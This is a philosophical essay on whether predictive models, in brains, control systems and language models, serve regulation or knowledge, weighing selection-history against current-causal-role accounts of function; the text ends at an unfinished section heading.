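# What makes a predictive model serve control: selection history and current causal role

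## Predicting in order to know and predicting in order to regulate

A predictive model is a structure whose states yield expectations about some variable, such as tomorrow's rainfall, the next word of a sentence or the amount of sugar in the blood. Such a model can be used to find out how things are. It can also be used for regulation, or control, which means keeping a variable near a target or within a range despite disturbances. Philosophers call what a thing is for, as opposed to what it merely happens to do, its function. They have argued for decades over what gives a thing its function, mostly about organs and behaviour in biology. The argument now bears on brains, which many neuroscientists describe as prediction machines, and on language models, which engineers train to predict text. In both cases someone may claim that a particular model is there for the sake of control, and it is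 not obvious what would make the claim true.

Two devices could forecast a room's temperature from recent readings, using identical sensors and programs, but for different purposes. One sends its forecast to a wall display to provide information. The other uses its forecast to regulate the temperature, sending it to a switch that turns on a heater whenever the forecast drops below the temperature the owner has set. Since the programs are identical, whatever makes the difference lies outside them.

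Two facts outside the program seem relevant. The heater's forecast helps keep the room warm, and a manufacturer installed the forecasting program because it has that effect. Both are true of a shop-bought heater, so nobody has to decide which one matters. But suppose an electrician mistakenly connects the display's forecasting unit to a heater, nobody notices, and the room stays comfortable all winter. The forecast now helps keep the temperature steady, although nobody put it there for that purpose. Someone who considers what the unit does will be inclined to say it is for regulation, while someone who considers why it is there will say it is not, or not yet.

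### Epistemic and instrumental inference

In *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* (2015), the neuroscientist Anil Seth discusses a version of this contrast in the brain. He works within predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain uses a model of the causes of its sensory signals to predict those signals, and reduces the prediction error, the gap between the predicted and actual signals. The brain can reduce this error through perception, by revising the model until the prediction fits the signal, or through active inference, by acting to make the signal fit the prediction. Which of these happens depends partly on precision, the estimated reliability of a signal. To move an arm, the brain must briefly give little weight to the error signals from the arm, since otherwise it would drop the prediction that the arm is moving.

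Most histories of predictive processing begin with Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physiologist who treated perception as a kind of inference. Seth instead begins with cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of feedback and control, and especially with the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. Ashby held that organisms survive by keeping certain essential variables, such as blood pressure and blood sugar, within limits. Seth argues from this that perception grows out of a more basic need to keep those variables stable, called homeostasis, and that its purpose is not to build a detailed inner picture of the world.

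In *Inference to the Best Prediction*, a reply to Wanja Wiese's commentary in the same collection, Seth called active inference epistemic when the emphasis is on revealing the causes of sensory signals and instrumental when it is on control. Turning a cup round to see its far side is epistemic, as is any movement a brain selects because it might confirm or refute a perceptual hypothesis, or decide between two rivals. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) adds that in instrumental inference a prior expectation can work as a set point, like the temperature on a thermostat. If the signal departs from the expected value, the body's reflexes change the regulated variable rather than the expectation.

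*We Are Beast Machines* (Seth, 2021), an essay in *Nautilus*, gives the example of catching a cricket ball. Expert fielders keep moving so that the angle of their gaze to the ball keeps increasing, but at a steadily decreasing rate. A fielder who manages this will intercept the ball without having to work out where it will land and run there. The fielder predicts how the ball will look during the run, and these predictions help to keep it looking that way.

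The robot in Seth's 2015 papers is a harder case. In 2006 Josh Bongard and colleagues described a four-legged "starfish" robot that had to learn to walk with no information about its own shape. As Seth recounts the experiment, the robot started with a range of candidate self-models, which were simulated bodies with different configurations. It made random movements and scored each model by how well it predicted the resulting signals about the position of the robot's body. It then looked for movements on which the best models' predictions differed, made those movements, and ranked the models again. It copied and mutated the better models to form a new population, and repeated the cycle until it had a self-model from which it could develop a controller for walking. When the robot lost a leg, large prediction errors returned, and it went through the cycle again to develop a new gait for its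 altered body.

Seth says that the accuracy of the self-model doesn't matter, and that ["what matters is whether it works"]. By his own account, that is slightly too strong, because the robot ranks its self-models by how accurately they predict the signals that follow each movement. The robot doesn't need a self-model that closely resembles its physical body, as the longer of the two papers puts it. The experiment also mixes the two kinds of inference. The robot makes its disambiguating movements to learn about its body, which is epistemic, and it learns about its body in order to walk, which is instrumental. Seth allows for such mixtures, since he describes a continuum between epistemic and instrumental inference, but he doesn't say what determines a model's place on it.

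Seth applies the distinction to the inside of the body because an unexpected level of blood sugar or blood oxygen is likely to harm an organism, whereas an unexpected sight is often harmless and sometimes welcome. In *Being a beast machine*, Seth and Tsakiris (2018) extend it to selfhood because they think predictions used to regulate the body can explain why the experience of being an embodied self is stable over time and unlike the experience of an object.

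### What "geared towards" leaves open

Seth writes that predictive modelling of the body's interior is "geared towards allostasis and homeostasis rather than accurate representation". (Allostasis is stability through change, as when blood pressure rises briefly to keep a person who stands up from fainting.) He uses similar phrases in later work. In the Nautilus essay, he writes that emotions and moods regulate the essential variables and that this is "what they are for". In the 2025 paper, he writes of the "functional role" of inference about the body and the "broad function" of control-oriented predictions.

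All of these are claims about function, which go beyond describing what happens. A brain's prediction of blood pressure usually matches the actual pressure fairly well, and it also helps bring that pressure about. Calling the prediction "geared towards" regulation treats the second effect as its purpose without giving grounds for the choice. Seth mentions two kinds of grounds in different places. In the 2025 paper, he proposes that the need for allostasis may have been the evolutionary driver of predictive processing, which is a claim about the past. His account of expectations as set points is a claim about how the brain works now. The Nautilus essay does not separate the two in its last lines, where the predictive machinery "evolved, develops, and operates from moment-to-moment" in the light of a drive to stay alive. This may do no harm in a theory of what experience is like, since a healthy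 animal's present physiology mostly does what its ancestors' physiology did, but it leaves the question about the electrician's mistake unanswered.

### Function, accident and usefulness

The stock example in the literature is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a throbbing sound. Both effects are regular and follow from the way the heart is built, but pumping is its function and the sound is an accident, a by-product of pumping. The sound is useful to a doctor with a stethoscope and may even save the patient's life, but that doesn't make producing it a function of the heart. The effects of the wall display can be sorted in the same way. Its function is to inform the people in the room with its forecast. The little heat its circuits give off is an accident. A landlord who can see the display through the window might use it to guess whether the tenants are at home, but that isn't its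 function either.

A thing can also have a function that it fails to perform. A heart in cardiac arrest is still supposed to pump, and a heater's forecast based on a faulty sensor is still a forecast for regulation, though a bad one. So whether a model is for control depends on more than whether it currently controls something or whether somebody could benefit from using it that way.

One candidate answer is selection history. On the selected-effects, or etiological, account, a thing's function is the past effect that explains why things of its kind are there. *Function and Teleology*, a handbook chapter, gives the example of windscreen wipers, which manufacturers put on cars because they can remove water. For organs, natural selection takes the manufacturer's place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* describes such theories as backward-looking because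 they count only those effects of a trait that contributed to the past selection of organisms with that trait. *The Strangeness of Functions* starts from the observation that biologists who give a trait a function often mean to explain why the trait exists. A heart's pumping cannot cause that same heart to exist, since the heart has to exist before it can pump, but the pumping of earlier hearts can explain, through selection, why today's hearts exist. By this standard, a forecast is for regulation if earlier forecasts of its kind helped to regulate something and people, or evolution, kept the kind going for that reason.

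The other candidate is current causal role. On this account, a part's function is its present contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. The classic statement is Robert Cummins's essay "Functional Analysis", which the anthology *Nature's Purposes* prints among the non-historical approaches, under the heading "Don't Look Back". To find a function, one chooses a system and one of its capacities, then works out how the parts produce that capacity. In the example, the system is the room with its heater, and the capacity is staying warm while the weather changes. The forecast contributes by switching on the heater before the room gets cold, and this is its function regardless of who connected the wires or why. The choice of system matters because the same part may contribute to several capacities of several systems.

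For most organs in healthy animals the two answers agree. They could differ in a case from Godfrey-Smith (2025), *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*. He used it for a different purpose, to object to the ambitious form of predictive processing, on which all behaviour serves to reduce surprise in an organism's sensory input. A male funnel-web spider can spend decades in his den, ambushing passing prey. He meets fewer surprises by staying in than by going out, but no female will come to him, so selection favours males that risk leaving. Seth had answered similar objections by pointing out that an organism must let some things change to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a matter of keeping things the same.

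Suppose a predictive process keeps a spider in his den and so helps him stay alive and in good condition. A causal-role theorist can call that contribution the function of the process. Whether it is also a selected effect depends on whether the process, by keeping his ancestors safe, helped them leave more offspring in the end. Godfrey-Smith concludes that prediction serves action, rather than the reverse. This is compatible with the idea of instrumental prediction, which already holds that prediction serves something else, but it counts against the assumption that prediction must always serve homeostasis.

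### How a language model comes about and how it runs

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers in its network. Large models have billions of weights or more.

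In pre-training, engineers fit the weights to a large and fixed body of text. For a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the quantity to minimise is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the weights and p_θ for the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a model that gave this token a probability of one half incurs a penalty of about 0.69, and a model that gave it one in a hundred incurs about 4.6. After each batch of text an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. The text stays the same whatever the model predicts, so at this stage the predictions have no influence on what they are predictions of.

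In post-training, developers then train the model further on demonstrations of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards for answers that pass some test. The model still learns to predict a given text when it trains on demonstrations, but with rewards it produces its own text, a person or a program scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

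Deployment is the use of a trained model in a product or process, usually with its weights fixed. Software picks a token using the model's probabilities and adds it to the text, which then becomes the model's next input. The finished text may go to a reader or to another program that executes it as a command. Seth notes that AI systems, including language models, have typically interacted with their environment only passively, but that developers increasingly deploy language models as agents that carry out tasks in software.

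The training objective, the use of the model in deployment, or the dynamics inside the network might settle whether such a model predicts for the sake of control. The training objective is a kind of history, since it concerns what the weights had to achieve in pre-training and post-training to reach their current values. The other two concern the model's current role in a containing system. For deployment, that system is the product or process around the model. For internal dynamics, it is the network itself as it generates text, and the question is whether some of its parts keep an internal variable near a target.

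A language model could replace the forecasting program in both devices. A company runs one copy to display a hall's expected temperature on a screen, and a second copy, with the same weights and input, to output the number that sets the hall's boiler. The copies share a training history and perform the same computation until the number leaves the network. The two predictions therefore have the same purpose if either training history or computation determines what a prediction is for, but only the second is for regulation if deployment determines it.

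## Why a model's structure does not show what it is for

The forecasting programs in the wall display and the heater were identical by stipulation. But an engineer who sets out to regulate a room can end up with the same program as one who only wants to report on it, even though one might suspect that their programs would differ. This happens in a standard case in control theory (the branch of engineering that deals with regulation) that is simple enough to work out by hand.

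### One filter in two devices

Let x(t) be the difference, in degrees, between a room's temperature and a target of 20 °C at step t. It changes according to

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

where u(t) is the warmth that a heating and cooling unit adds or removes, and w(t) is a random disturbance such as a draught. A thermometer gives the reading y(t) = x(t) + v(t), where v(t) is measurement error. Disturbances and errors average zero, follow a bell curve and are independent of one another. Each has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1.

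The best way to track x from such readings is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It keeps an estimate z(t) of the current deviation. Its forecast for the next step is z(t) + u(t), because the disturbance is as likely to push the temperature up as down. When the next reading arrives, the filter moves from its forecast part of the way towards the reading:

z(t+1) = z(t) + u(t) + L × (y(t+1) − z(t) − u(t))

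The gain L sets how far it moves. If the forecast's error has variance S, the best gain is S/(S+1), where the 1 is the variance of the thermometer's error. A poor forecast therefore gives a high gain, and the filter relies more on the thermometer. The corrected estimate has an error variance of S/(S+1) as well, and the next disturbance adds 1 to it. Once the filter has settled down, S is the same at every step, so

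S = S/(S+1) + 1, which simplifies to S² = S + 1.

The positive solution is S = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618, and the gain is 1.618/2.618 ≈ 0.618. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general equations for systems with many variables, which reduce to these when every coefficient and noise variance is 1.

When the filter is in the display, nothing heats or cools the room, so u is always 0 and the forecast equals the current estimate. The disturbances accumulate, and the variance of x grows by 1 at each step. If the room starts at the target, a deviation of 10 degrees is not unusual after a hundred steps.

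In the heater, let u(t) = −z(t), so that the unit removes the deviation the filter estimates. Then x(t+1) = x(t) − z(t) + w(t), which is the error in the estimate plus one new disturbance. Its variance is 0.618 + 1 = 1.618 for as long as the device runs. The forecast for the next step, z(t) + u(t), is always 0, the target.

If both filters have forecast a deviation of 0 and both thermometers read 2 degrees, the filters estimate the deviation at 1.24 degrees. The display shows 1.24 as its forecast for the next step, while the other device cools the room by 1.24 degrees and forecasts 0.

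The gain is the same in both because the action cancels out of the filter's error. Subtracting the equation for z from the equation for x gives

x(t+1) − z(t+1) = (1 − L) × (x(t) − z(t) + w(t)) − L × v(t+1)

and u doesn't appear in it. The filter takes its own device's action into account when it forecasts, so acting makes the room no easier or harder to predict. The two forecasts are equally accurate, with an error variance of 1.618, although one wanders with the temperature and the other never changes. One might want to say that a forecast that always equals the target is really an instruction, but the filter's equations don't settle that either.

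The term u does not show that a program is for controlling the heater. Although a display in an unheated room could omit the term, a display in the heated room would need it, because a filter that ignored the heater would give the tenants bad forecasts of the next hour's temperature.

### The separation principle

The two filters would match with other numbers too, because of the separation principle, which holds for problems with linear dynamics, bell-curve noise and penalties that grow with the square of the deviation and of the control effort. For such problems the best controller is a Kalman filter followed by a rule that multiplies its estimate by a control gain. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a designer can choose the control gain as if the controller could see the true state, design the filter from the sensor and noise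 models, and then join the two. The penalties appear in Tian and colleagues' formula for the control gain but not in their formula for the filter.

If the room's owner minds only deviations, the best action is −z. If the owner minds a unit of squared effort as much as a unit of squared deviation, the best action is −0.618z, and the variance of x rises from 1.618 to about 1.789. (The number 0.618 appears again because the equation for the control gain then has the same form as the equation for S.) The filter is the same for both owners and would be the same for a third who wanted no regulation.

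*The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) points out that a proof of the principle has to rule out that some nonlinear controller could extract more information from the readings, and that early treatments often skipped this step.

The separation principle also has limits. In *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025) study systems in which an action changes what the sensor can detect. In their extreme case, the sensor picks up only noise unless the controller acts. If the initial estimate is exactly on target, the standard controller does nothing, so it gets no information from the sensor and its estimate stays on target whatever the true state does. The best filter gains in such a system depend on the actions, so an engineer could infer something about the policy a working filter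 had served from its gains, which is not possible in the ordinary linear case.

### Every good regulator is a model

Even if a filter can be the same whether or not it regulates anything, perhaps anything that regulates well must contain a model. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They thought the result gave the study of the brain a new basis, since a brain that regulates for its owner's survival would have to model its environment.

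Conant and Ashby's proof concerns a system whose events occur with fixed probabilities, a regulator that responds to them, and an outcome that depends on both. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are, is as low as possible. For example, the events might be cold, mild and hot mornings. If a regulator sometimes responds to a cold morning in one way and sometimes in another, and the two responses lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by more often choosing the response whose outcome is already more common. A regulator that achieves the lowest possible outcome entropy can therefore vary its response to a cold morning only where the variation makes no difference to the outcome. It would do just as well if it kept one of those responses for each kind of morning and dropped the rest. It would then have one fixed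 response to each event, and Conant and Ashby call this mapping from events to responses a model.

That is much weaker than the title. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is more complicated than necessary, so "every" should read "every simplest". They also use a weak notion of a model. If one response suits all mornings, a regulator that always gives it satisfies the theorem, even though its response reveals little about the weather. Low entropy means only that the outcomes are alike. A regulator that holds a room at exactly 40 °C day and night has an entropy of zero, so the theorem does not distinguish the right temperature from a wrong one. Conant and Ashby do start from a set of "good" events, but they replace it with entropy before the proof begins.

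Even a stronger theorem of this kind would show only that a regulator must contain a model, not that a given model regulates anything or that regulating is its job. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), which belongs to the same line of work, names the internal model principle as the rigorous counterpart in modern control theory. According to that principle, under suitable conditions, a controller can cancel a class of disturbances perfectly only if it contains a working copy of the process that generates them. To cancel a daily temperature cycle, for instance, a controller needs some part that goes through the same cycle. A purpose can therefore constrain a structure, but an almanac program that predicts the daily cycle for curious readers also contains such a part.

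The filter in the heated room shows that a good regulator may contain very little of a model. The filter's forecast is always 0, so its estimate is always 0.618 times the latest reading, and the action is −0.618 times that reading. An engineer could replace the filter with an amplifier that multiplies the reading by −0.618. The room would behave exactly the same way, though the device would contain nothing that people would normally call a forecast.

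### The good set in the 2025 theorem

Artificial life researchers, who build simulated creatures and simple robots, have produced many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) accommodate these agents with a different notion of model and a theorem that covers every good regulator, simple or complicated.

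Their agent is anything whose current internal state determines its next action and, together with the next sensor value, its next state. The environment's state and the agent's action determine the environment's next state and the sensor value. Everything is deterministic, so the starting states of the agent and environment determine all that follows.

The good set contains the pairs of agent and environment states that count as satisfactory. A regulating set is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once it is inside. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists.

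For example, suppose a toy thermostat controls a room that warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off if the new temperature is 20 °C or more, and otherwise turns it on. The good set contains every pair of heater state and temperature with a temperature from 19 to 21 °C. If the heater is on at 19 °C, the room reaches 20 °C and the heater goes off. The room then falls to 19 °C and the heater goes on again. The pairs (on, 19) and (off, 20) form a regulating set.

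An interpretation map assigns to each state of the agent a set of environment states, which an observer can treat as the states the agent "believes" possible. The regulating set supplies one such map. The observer reads the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19 °C when it is on and at 20 °C when it is off. To be consistent, the map must ensure that after an action and a sensor value, the new belief includes every environment state that the old belief, the action and the sensor value leave open. It may also include others, since the agent is allowed to forget. For example, when the thermostat starts with a belief in 19 °C, heats for one step and reads at least 20, it correctly moves to a belief in 20 °C.

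The good set gives a second map, from each agent state to the environment states that would satisfy the agent's goal. For the thermostat, these are 19, 20 and 21 °C in every agent state. Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs that update consistently, always fall within its goal, and are non-empty in at least one agent state. The proof is short because the two maps are the regulating set and the good set, taken one agent state at a time.

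Under the theorem, an observer can attribute different beliefs to the same system. The toy thermostat has a larger regulating set that also includes (on, 20) and (off, 21). An observer who uses this set will say that the thermostat, when on, believes the room is at 19 or 20 °C. Nothing in the thermostat makes one reading correct. The attributed model can also be trivial. A doorstop has one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, and Virgo and colleagues advise against taking that belief very seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue.

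For the question of what a model is for, though, the important choice is the good set, which Virgo and colleagues say is "imposed on the system by the observer". The set may be part of the designer's specification if the agent is a robot, or represent a biologist's knowledge or hypothesis about evolutionary history if it is an organism. In both examples the norm comes from outside the dynamics, and the theorem takes it as given. Virgo and colleagues also suggest that the good set could be the states in which the system still exists, but they don't develop the idea.

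The same device can count as a good regulator or not, depending on the good set. If the good set contains all temperatures below 21 °C, the thermostat with its two-pair regulating set becomes a good regulator for keeping a cellar cool. If it contains every possible pair, all agents are good regulators. The wall display can qualify in a less trivial way. Suppose a deterministic version of it always shows a number within one degree of the room's temperature, and the good set consists of the pairs in which the two are that close. The display then counts as a good regulator of the match between itself and the room, though it has no effect on the temperature. So the theorem applies equally to a device for finding out the temperature and a device for controlling it, and the distinction between them comes from the choice of good set.

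### The marks that control leaves on a model

The Kalman filter may be a special case because it tracks one variable, which is all its owner cares about, and has enough memory. Machine-learning researchers usually work with models that are too small to capture everything in their environment, and what such a model is for can matter a great deal.

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of how its environment responds to actions, then uses the model to choose actions that bring high reward. Researchers usually fit the model for accuracy but judge the agent by its reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the gap between these two aims. They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running animal. On data that covered the whole range of situations, they found no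 clear relation between a model's accuracy and the reward it led to. They also took a cart model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make control worse without making predictions worse. The reward fell to 98, while accuracy on the test data slightly improved. Checking the accuracy of these two models would therefore not show which one was good for balancing a pole.

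Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to fit models for their use instead. Planning methods of the kind they discuss work with a value function v, which rates how promising each state is. They improve the ratings with the Bellman update

new v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount on the future, and E is the average over what the policy might do and what the model says might follow. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same updates. They may disagree about everything else. A model that gets a room's temperature right and the pattern of sunlight on the carpet wrong is as good as a perfect one for heating, provided the pattern has no bearing on the reward or on later temperatures.

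Grimm and colleagues then compared models of restricted capacity, some fitted for value equivalence and others for accuracy. Those fitted for value equivalence led to better control in the settings they report, particularly when capacity was most restricted. A small model fitted for accuracy uses some of its capacity to represent details that don't matter for control, such as the carpet. So the details a model leaves out can reflect its purpose.

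The more purposes a model serves, the harder it is to infer them from its structure. For an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, Grimm and colleagues show that the set of models equivalent for m independent policies and k independent value functions has a dimension of at most |S|(|S||A| − mk). With ten states, two actions and two policies, this reaches zero at ten value functions. Only the true model is then left, so a model that has to support every kind of control is the same as one that is accurate about everything.

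In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) continued to train a world model (a learned model of an environment, here one that predicts a compressed code of the next image) on a task of pushing a block to a goal. The first extra pass over the data cut the model's next-step prediction error by 32% and raised the success rate of its plans from 90% to 94.4%. Four more passes cut the remaining error by another 11%, but the success rate hardly changed. Across the fifteen checkpoints, one from each of the five passes in three training runs, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. Cheung and He warn that their tests can't detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points, so they could have missed a small benefit. Still, the accuracy gained in the later passes seems to have been about things that mattered little for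 planning.

That shows that accuracy and usefulness can differ, but not whether we could tell from a model's internals which of them it had been fitted for. Vakalis (2026) comes closer to answering that question in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*. She trained world models on different targets in a simulated environment with four variables that matter, then tested how well a simple readout could recover those variables from the model's internal state. The readout recovered 10% of their variance when the target was a single value, and 76.5% when the target covered all four variables. As she raised the number of independent predictions from one to four, the number of variables the model stored also rose from one to four.

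In this case, one could infer something about a model's training from its structure, but the same work gives several reasons for caution. When the four variables were visible in every image and the model also had to reconstruct the images, it stored all four even with a single reward. A model may also lack a detail for reasons unrelated to control. In another environment, a model that Vakalis trained purely to predict the next token did not store a statistic that would have helped it, apparently because tracking it would have reduced the loss by only about 0.3%. She describes this analysis as exploratory. And where a variable was only just detectable, some training runs stored it and others with the same architecture and data did not, so a difference between two models can be due to chance.

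Tian and colleagues provide the clearest example of a model that was trained for control but whose structure doesn't show it. Their method learns a representation only by predicting the costs that a controller tries to minimize, never the sensor readings, which is about as control-oriented as training can be. They prove that, with enough data, the method's state estimates come close to those of the Kalman filter, apart from a change of coordinates. The proof assumes that every part of the state eventually affects the cost. Under that assumption, the model can't leave out any part of the state as irrelevant to control, so training for control and training for accuracy produce essentially the same state estimates.

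Sensitivity to actions might be a more promising sign of control than missing detail. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) notes that a world model can predict well because scenes mostly continue as before, yet respond only weakly when the action changes. Such a model is of little use to a planner, which has to compare possible actions. So a sharp separation between the effects of different actions is some evidence that someone meant the model for planning. This evidence is not conclusive, because an accident investigator needs the same sensitivity to work out what would have happened if the driver had braked, and has nothing to control.

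Suppose an engineer finds an unlabelled model that forecasts temperature well, responds sharply to changes in the heater setting and does not represent the sunlight on the carpet. She would be right to guess that somebody trained it to heat a room. But this is a guess about the model's past, and the model would still have all three features if the owner had since disconnected the heater and sent the forecasts to a screen. To find out whether the model helps to keep the room warm now, she would have to trace the wires, or alter a forecast and see whether the temperature changes. If the heater were disconnected, this would be the reverse of the electrician's mistake, because the forecast would be there to regulate the temperature but would no longer do so. Neither the numbers in the model nor the wiring would settle what it is for.

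## Function as what a thing was selected to do

If the engineer could look up the unlabelled model's past, she would find out why somebody installed and kept it. On the selected-effects account, she would then know what it is for. Most of the difficulties the account raises for predictive models first appeared in the debate about biology.

### Wright's formula and the missing rivals

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that to give a thing's function is to explain why the thing is there. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, described much of the literature of the next twenty years as a refinement of this idea. In the version from 1976 that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, the function of X is Z if and only if

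- Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
- X is there because it does Z.

Wright wanted the formula to cover artefacts as well as organs, so the "because" can refer to a manufacturer's decision or to natural selection. The formula fits healthy hearts, but a heart in cardiac arrest doesn't pump, so pumping is not a consequence of its being there. The formula therefore implies that pumping is not that heart's function, which makes malfunction impossible.

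Wright's formula also counts too many effects as functions. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, retells a counterexample that Christopher Boorse published in 1976. A hose in a laboratory leaks poisonous gas and knocks out every scientist who tries to mend it. The leak is still there because it knocks out the scientists, so by Wright's formula that should be its function. A forecasting program could meet the same conditions if a bug in the program froze the settings page its owner would use to delete it. Freezing the page would explain why the program is still there, but nobody would say that this is what the program is for.

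Neither thing beat a rival. The leaking hose, for example, did not take a sound hose's place by gassing people. In 1983 and 1984, Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan independently arrived at the view that a function is an effect that selection favoured, so a thing has a function only if it was selected over rivals.

Some ancestors of today's animals had hearts that pumped blood better than others did. These animals left more offspring, which inherited the same kind of heart, so that kind became more common and others rarer. Pumping is the heart's function because it gave that kind of heart its advantage. Under Neander's (1991) definition for physiology, an item's function is to do what earlier items of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (their success in passing on their genes, directly or through relatives) and that caused natural selection to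 favour the genotype that produces the item.

Hearts that pumped well also made a noise, so the noise spread along with the pumping. Defenders of the account deal with this by treating "selection for" as a causal notion, so that a trait is selected for an effect only if that effect helped cause its selection. Hearts would not have spread without moving blood, but silent ones that pumped equally well would have spread just as fast. The noise is therefore not a function of the heart, even though it reliably accompanies the beat.

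Selection of this kind explains facts about populations. In a later restatement of his view, Garson doubts that it can explain why one particular zebra has stripes, which is a matter of inheritance and development. Selection explains why zebras in general have them, if the leading theory is right that stripes deter biting flies. Likewise, the claim that the brain's predictions about the body are for regulation, in this sense, is a claim about why animals in general have such predictions. Seth's proposal that the need for allostasis drove the evolution of predictive processing would, if true, provide this kind of explanation.

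The account also allows for malfunction. A thing's function depends on its history, so the thing can keep its function even when its present condition stops it from performing that function. Garson compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock, which are also matters of history. If an injury leaves an animal unable to predict its own blood pressure, the damaged tissue still has the function of predicting it, because the injury can't change what the same tissue did in the animal's ancestors. Likewise, the model whose owner disconnected the heater still has the function of heating the room. A major theme of Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) is that accounts without history cannot deal adequately with items that cannot perform their functions.

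### Recent selection and selection by learning

Selection may have favoured a trait long ago for something it no longer does. The forelimbs of the penguin's ancestors were once selected for flight, but nobody thinks a penguin's flippers are malfunctioning because it can't fly. In the early 1990s Paul Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith therefore restricted the relevant history to recent selection. In 1994 Godfrey-Smith defined a trait's functions as the effects that explain why natural selection has recently maintained it. Griffiths counted as recent the period in which the trait would have begun to regress if it had contributed nothing to fitness. So if a predictive process first spread because it helped animals find food, but selection has recently maintained it only because it steadies their temperature, its function is now to steady their temperature.

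However, selection on a trait can stop when every animal in a population has the same version of it. Harmful mutations usually supply some variation, and selection maintains the trait by removing them, but this need not always happen. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, proposed that a trait keeps its function through a period without selection as long as it remains useful. On this view, present usefulness matters even in a historical account, but only for keeping a function that earlier selection conferred.

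Natural selection is also too slow to explain every function in a brain. Part of the human visual cortex helps people recognise written words, but writing is too recent for that function to have evolved. Many defenders of the selected-effects account therefore hold that learning can create functions. For example, if a caged animal runs, jumps and pulls a lever, and only pulling the lever brings food, it comes to pull the lever more often than it runs or jumps. Its behaviours varied, and lever-pulling persisted because it brought food, so getting food is the function of lever-pulling, even if no animal of its species had ever seen a lever.

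Millikan treats each pull of the lever as a copy of earlier pulls, because on her view only things that reproduce or get copied can acquire functions directly. Garson drops this requirement in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2017). He thinks it may be more accurate to say that the animal retains one disposition and loses others, without any copying.

Garson's main evidence that retention without copying is common comes from synapses, the connections between neurons. Most neurons in the relevant layer of a normal cat's visual cortex respond to both eyes. In 1963 Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel reported that when a kitten could see with only one eye from birth, most of these neurons responded only to that eye after a few months. The neurons stayed that way when the other eye was uncovered. Kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept the normal proportion of neurons that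 respond to both, so disuse alone does not explain the change. The active synapses must somehow have driven out the inactive ones. Garson concludes that a surviving synapse acquires the function of doing whatever caused it to survive, which here is carrying visual information.

He argues that competition between synapses is a source of functions because it does everything that made natural selection a good candidate. It explains why the synapse is there, distinguishes the synapse's function from its accidental effects, and allows a synapse to have a function it can no longer perform. Someone who accepts natural selection as a source of functions for these reasons has no good ground for rejecting competition between synapses.

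Millikan can account for new brain functions in another way, as derived functions. Natural selection favoured the mechanism that matches an octopus's skin to its surroundings because it hid the animal. A skin pattern that no octopus has ever shown before still has the function of hiding this octopus here, and it derives that function from the mechanism that produced it. In the same way, a newly formed synapse can derive a function from the evolved mechanism that shapes synapses. Garson accepts that derived functions exist but thinks the kitten's case can be explained more directly without them.

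The two routes can lead to different conclusions about a learned predictive model. Under Hebb's rule, a connection grows stronger when one neuron frequently activates another, whether or not other connections weaken as a result. Garson denies that this process creates functions by itself, because it involves no selection. If a brain built a model of its own body purely by Hebb's rule, the model could still derive the function of regulation from an evolved learning mechanism, but it would not have acquired a new function by selection. A similar question is whether the algorithm that fits a language model's weights selects among rivals.

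Different kinds of selection can give the same thing conflicting functions. The brain's reward system may have an evolved function of pursuing things like food and sex, and a learned function of pursuing cocaine instead. Harriet Fagerberg regards such conflicts as an objection to the generalised account. Garson accepts them and adds that the traditional account has them too, because natural selection can favour an effect among individuals while working against it among groups. If Garson is right, a model can have two functions that conflict.

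### What counts as a population

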